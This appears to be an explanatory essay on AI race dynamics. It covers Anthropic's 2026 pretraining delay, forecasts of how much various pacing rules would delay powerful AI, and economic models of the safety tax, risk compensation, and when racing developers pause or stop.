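A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Karnofsky had expected the old policy to require a pause or slowdown after a similar finding. The February rewrite therefore made a difference within the year, although Anthropic might have avoided a pause or slowdown anyway by using the old policy's exception. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large gain in its Gemini models' abilities, so at least one competitor was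 already benefiting from what Amodei wanted to slow.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of each measure on the arrival of much more powerful AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
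|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days after each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting 14 days after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3 days |

For the six-week postponement, Lifland gives a single figure for the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which appears here in both columns.

These are medians from a computer model, and Lifland stresses that the results vary widely. The figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week postponement. The estimates are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting a date.

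A 14-day wait achieves more than a six-week postponement because the postponement happens once, and Anthropic's researchers can keep working during it with the same computers and existing models. When pretraining starts, they can use what they learned in the meantime. They lose two or three of the 42 days and make up about 95% of the time.

The 14-day wait recurs with every new model. During each wait, researchers work with an older, less capable assistant, so they finish the next model later, and that model starts helping them later. In the simulations, this delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about twice the length of a single wait.

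A delay can therefore set a company back much more than it slows the arrival of dangerous AI. Anthropic's next model might reach customers six weeks later, while dangerous AI arrives only two or three days later. Anthropic may still use the six weeks well by improving security, which protects the new model whenever it is ready. But postponing the model is an inefficient way to give researchers more time before AI becomes very powerful.

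Even the 60 to 90 day rule would provide only about 30 to 40% of one extra year, and Amodei wanted a year or two. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also proposed blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. That could add much more time, depending on where the government set the levels.

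Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far more than a year or two, because researchers aren't close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. He doubts that America could slow down for long enough alone, because its lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks safety needs.

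Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about the goal. If two extra years cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, Amodei would be right that the extra time greatly reduced the risk, but Lifland could still consider 5% unacceptable. They also disagree about how hard alignment is, since Amodei says the right choices can make the risks very small. If Lifland is right, the delays companies accepted in 2026 were only a tiny part of the time-to-deployment tax on safe superintelligence.

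### Why companies won't stop alone

Anthropic was willing to delay by weeks or months on its own, but not to promise a pause that might last years. The simplest explanation is that strong protection would take a very long time to build, and Karnofsky's account supports this, at least for security against states. But Anthropic would pause if everyone else did, even though the security work would take just as long, so the time required can't be the whole explanation. In a joint pause, its rivals would not overtake it while it did the work.

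The official reason for not pausing is that stopping alone wouldn't help. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would prompt governments to act, because companies may spend a long time unable to prove either that their models are safe or that they are dangerous. A company that stopped then might seem to be raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning that pushed others to act.

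A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated Anthropic's position with rough numbers. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when another company does, then Anthropic stopping alone would make the world less safe. But the argument depends on those two numbers, and every company has a reason to think that it is the careful one. If several companies think so, they will all keep going, and most of them will be wrong.

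People with no AI model to sell share part of the doubt about stopping alone, so it isn't just an excuse for making money. Lifland, for example, would resume development if negotiations with China failed, though as slowly as possible without losing the race. Unlike Anthropic, which wants others to agree before it stops, he would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious.

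Commercial motives clearly matter too. Karnofsky writes that he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and that crossing one of the old policy's higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company. He defends this on safety grounds, arguing that rules with huge costs and small benefits provoke a backlash. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Amodei published his plans less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The company had already raised $81 billion by then, so the plans could not reduce that amount.

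The offer to slow down together also does not prove that Anthropic would put safety ahead of profit. A company already ahead may lose little when everyone slows down, and Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

January should provide better evidence. Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining again if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on alignment and security. It would have to make that decision with rivals only a few months away and public shareholders watching.

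## Models of whether cheap safety would make races safe

If a precaution barely hurts a developer's competitive position, the developer gains almost nothing by skipping it. A race between developers should then be about as safe as the best precautions they know of can make it, however fiercely they compete. This fits the game that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013, in which a lower safety tax always reduced the risk of disaster.

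Later models complicate this answer because companies may respond to cheaper safety by building something more dangerous. Going slowly may also be the most important precaution, and it usually puts a company at a disadvantage in a race.

### Safety that gets harder as AI improves

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. If X_p is the amount spent on performance and X_s the amount spent on safety, then

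performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β set how quickly more computing improves safety and performance. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance.

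When θ is low, the simple answer holds: even evenly matched developers keep their systems safe, because performance does little to undo their safety work. When θ is high, evenly matched developers neglect safety. θ can also be negative, for instance if customers refuse to buy a self-driving car that isn't safe.

The same number determines whether cheaper computing makes a race safer. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds start at four to one, and the developer uses four times as much computing. The risk of disaster then falls from 20% to 15% if θ is 0.5, but rises to 26% if θ is 1.5. For identical developers, cheaper computing increases safety when θ is below α/β and reduces it when θ is above.

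A low cost of safety today is weak evidence about θ. When p is 1, p^(−θ) is 1 for any θ, so two technologies can be equally easy to make safe now but differ greatly later.

θ also matters to a government that wants to subsidize one developer's computing. With a low θ, helping the weaker developer does little harm, because both can stay safe while competing closely. With a high θ, the same help closes the gap and gives both a reason to cut corners, so it is usually safer to help the leader. But a small subsidy to the leader can backfire too, if its rivals take more risks to catch up. A subsidy large enough to put them out of contention can make the risk as low as the government likes, since the winner no longer has to hurry.

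Helping the more careful developer doesn't reliably make a race safer either. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, says such help usually works if the rival sees almost no danger, but may lead the rival to take more risks if the two developers differ only moderately. Jensen thought a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than simply changing prices.

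### Using up the safety

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, an effect known as risk compensation. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), Philip Trammell models this effect for a single AI laboratory, so competition plays no part.

People outside the laboratory do an amount S of safety work. The laboratory then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is or how widely it deploys it. It pays nothing for S, so the safety tax is zero. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and

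chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

Doubling the safety work therefore lets the laboratory double C at the same risk. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the laboratory and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the AI. It chooses C to maximize

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

A small increase in C raises the first factor in the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the second in the proportion 1/S. The laboratory stops where these are equal, at C = S − k, or deploys nothing if S is less than k. If it does deploy, the chance of survival is

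e^(−(1 − k/S))

If k is zero, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does, because the laboratory uses all of that work to build a more capable AI. If k is positive, as it would be for people who like their lives as they are, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With little safety work, the laboratory finds the AI too dangerous to deploy and everyone survives, but with more, it finds the risk worth taking. Safety work improves the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the laboratory thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe.

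This depends on the laboratory always having something to gain from a higher C. The table shows what happens when k is 1, first with no limit on C and then with a ceiling of 3:

| Safety work (S) | C without a ceiling | Chance of survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
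| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Once C reaches the ceiling, the laboratory can't trade further safety work for capability, so all of that work raises the chance of survival. Aircraft followed roughly this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying so much more common that more people died. But an airline gains little from flying recklessly, so later improvements mostly made passengers safer. Racing drivers are further from their ceiling, since going slightly faster can win them the race.

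In 2024, Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* argued that AI developers would respond to better safety measures by taking only a little more risk, because worries about safety weren't holding them back much. A developer already going as fast as it can cannot speed up when AI becomes safer. Trammell expected this compensation to become stronger if AI came to offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

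That had begun to happen by late 2026, when Anthropic was holding back new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Better classifiers would lead directly to wider use of stronger models. Total risk could then rise if those models also posed dangers the classifiers don't address, such as loss of control.

Mistaken confidence makes the problem worse, so a safety measure that only looks effective can do more harm than no measure. If k is zero and the laboratory believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses a C twice as high, and the chance of survival falls from 37% to 14%.

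Adding rivals doesn't remove the problem. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive model of competing developers and gives risk compensation as one reason a safety breakthrough might not make AI safer.

### When going slowly is the precaution

In several models from 2026, speed itself is dangerous because capability can grow faster than people learn to control it. The main precaution is then to wait, so safety still slows a company down even if its tests and safety training cost little.

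Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances by itself at a speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge. After that, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any moment. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

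In the simplest version, the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) has the same value λ whenever a company is ahead of safety. For two companies that start level with each other and with safety, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race forever and can't sustain a slower pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race forever or both keep to the speed of safety.
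- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the speed of safety is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

The lower threshold comes from comparing two racing companies with two that move at speed g. Racing makes both faster by 1 − g, which adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of each company's profits. If that gain exceeds the hazard, both prefer to race. The upper threshold concerns a company whose rival will race regardless. Slowing down reduces its growth rate by (1 − g)α, so it slows only if the hazard it avoids exceeds this loss.

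In the middle case, both companies prefer the slower pace but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Even when the hazard is high, a leader may keep racing if safety has already fallen far behind, because it may lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

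Safety work can help or hurt, depending on what it changes. Faster safety research raises g, which lowers both thresholds and makes restraint easier to sustain. Work that makes a rushed AI less dangerous lowers the hazard λ. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Cutting λ from 0.6 to 0.4 would then mean that companies that could have avoided all risk would always race instead. They would face a 55% chance of disaster within two units of time, which would keep growing after that.

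Fast safety research doesn't always prevent a race either. If the hazard grows in proportion to how far a company is ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the companies do. This is because the gap widens so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide a model until deployment, it can cheat and build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle case, restraint survives only if the lag before deployment is short enough, and making the technology less dangerous lowers that limit. With the same numbers as before and a discount rate of 3, lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest lag that restraint can survive to about a seventh.

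*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a larger potential disaster does not make companies more careful. In its model, a company that waits gets almost nothing if its rival succeeds, and suffers the same catastrophe as everyone else if its rival fails. The harm from a catastrophe therefore counts equally against going first and going second, so its size does not affect the choice between them.

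The two models differ on whether a company can reduce the danger by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading company can do so by pausing, because only the more advanced company creates the danger and its rival can see the pause and respond. In the other model, a company that expects its rival to deploy anyway can't protect itself by waiting. Fear of catastrophe leads companies to hold back only when doing so would make the catastrophe less likely.

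### When to stop, and whether the rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models two companies that can stop for good but can't slow down. It assumes that developing the technology is dangerous but using what already exists is not, so the danger ends once both companies have stopped.

Suppose the hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, and each company can see immediately when the other stops. If a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, both companies stop when the hazard reaches α, which happens at

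time = (1/κ) × ln(α/λ₀)

Adding up the hazard until then gives

total risk = 1 − e^(−(α − λ₀)/κ)

If α and κ are both 0.5 and λ₀ is 0.1, the companies stop after 3.2 units of time, with a total risk of 55%. If a free safety measure makes every stage of development half as dangerous, the companies continue until 4.6 and the total risk rises to 59%. They stop at the same hazard as before but go through more stages to reach it, and each stage adds risk. Halving the reward for progress instead would cut the total risk from 55% to 26%.

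Stopping becomes harder when news of it travels slowly. A company that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, while the rival keeps creating danger for both. If the average delay is too long, both companies may race forever, which makes disaster certain. In a version with a constant hazard λ and a discount rate r, this can happen when the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

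Again, a less dangerous technology requires more transparency. With r = 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the limit is 15 units of time if λ is 1, but only 7 if λ is 0.6.

Companies also have to trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop racing. With very low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Between those levels, they may either stop at once or race to disaster.

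Faster news can make this worse, because a company that agreed to stop at a set time may instead wait for proof that its rival has stopped. In one example, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The technology is so dangerous that an agreed stop can still work if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If news is faster than that, the companies would rather wait for proof. Being the first to stop is worthwhile only if the average delay is below about 0.56 units.

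### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race of this kind numerically. In the model, three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger rises with the AI's capability and the speed of progress, and falls with safety knowledge, which takes time to accumulate.

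Gan fitted the model to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which an 18-month race carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real laboratory.

In that race, each laboratory puts half its computing power into capability research. If they all followed a rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, each would put in 0.06%, the same progress would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to 5.8%.

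The difference comes from how much safety a laboratory demands in return for a month's delay. Under the common rule, nobody loses ground to a rival, so a month is worth waiting if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

N is the number of laboratories, r is the discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The discount rate counts three times because each laboratory considers only its own third of the danger its speed creates. The formula has no term for the cost of precautions, so cheaper precautions wouldn't lower the 8.25%.

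Safety research still reduces the risk, but much less than the common rule does:

| Share of computing spent on safety | Share that racing laboratories spend on capability research | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The laboratories in this model take the extra computing for safety from what would otherwise serve customers. They earn nothing from customers during the race, so they give up almost nothing by doing this. But even when they devote five times as much computing to safety, a 53.6% risk remains, partly because they speed up until they have no computing left to add.

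Better safety methods lose some of their effect in the same way. If the laboratories learned 25% more from a month of safety research, the risk at their original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would go faster, so the risk would be 66%. Halving the advantage of a head start would do more, lowering the risk to 49%.

One laboratory slowing down alone would reduce the risk only a little. If it cut its research to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but does not limit the pace of development.

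The 4.1% figure depends on a very long wait. If a common rule could delay the outcome by at most 12 months, with 5% of computing spent on safety, the risk would still be 47%. The benefit also depends on the laboratories learning about safety as time passes. If they didn't, waiting would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. If the race carried a 25% risk without the rule, the rule would lower it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

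### When a small tax is enough

A cheap precaution makes a race safe if it takes almost no time and deals with the danger at whatever level of capability companies would choose anyway. Screening requests to a finished model for ones about weapons comes close to meeting these conditions, now that it adds little to computing costs. But if fear of misuse had kept a company from releasing a stronger model, the screening may lead the company to release it, which would offset some of the added safety.

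For a small safety tax to make races safe, it also has to stay small as AI improves, and a tiny lead can't be enough to win the race. In the short race that Han and colleagues modeled, even a slight speed advantage could make unsafe work spread.

The race stays dangerous if learning to control advanced AI takes years and the winner gains a great deal. A smaller prize, fewer competitors, or a speed limit that binds everyone would reduce what a company loses by waiting, but cheaper tests and classifiers would not. In Gan's model, publishing every advance immediately would also reduce that loss, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some results, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish.

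Preventing loss of control seems more likely to need that kind of waiting than everyday good behavior does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, researchers who want to make restraint easier do better to shorten the wait than to make a rushed system somewhat less dangerous, because a safer rushed system can also make rushing more attractive.
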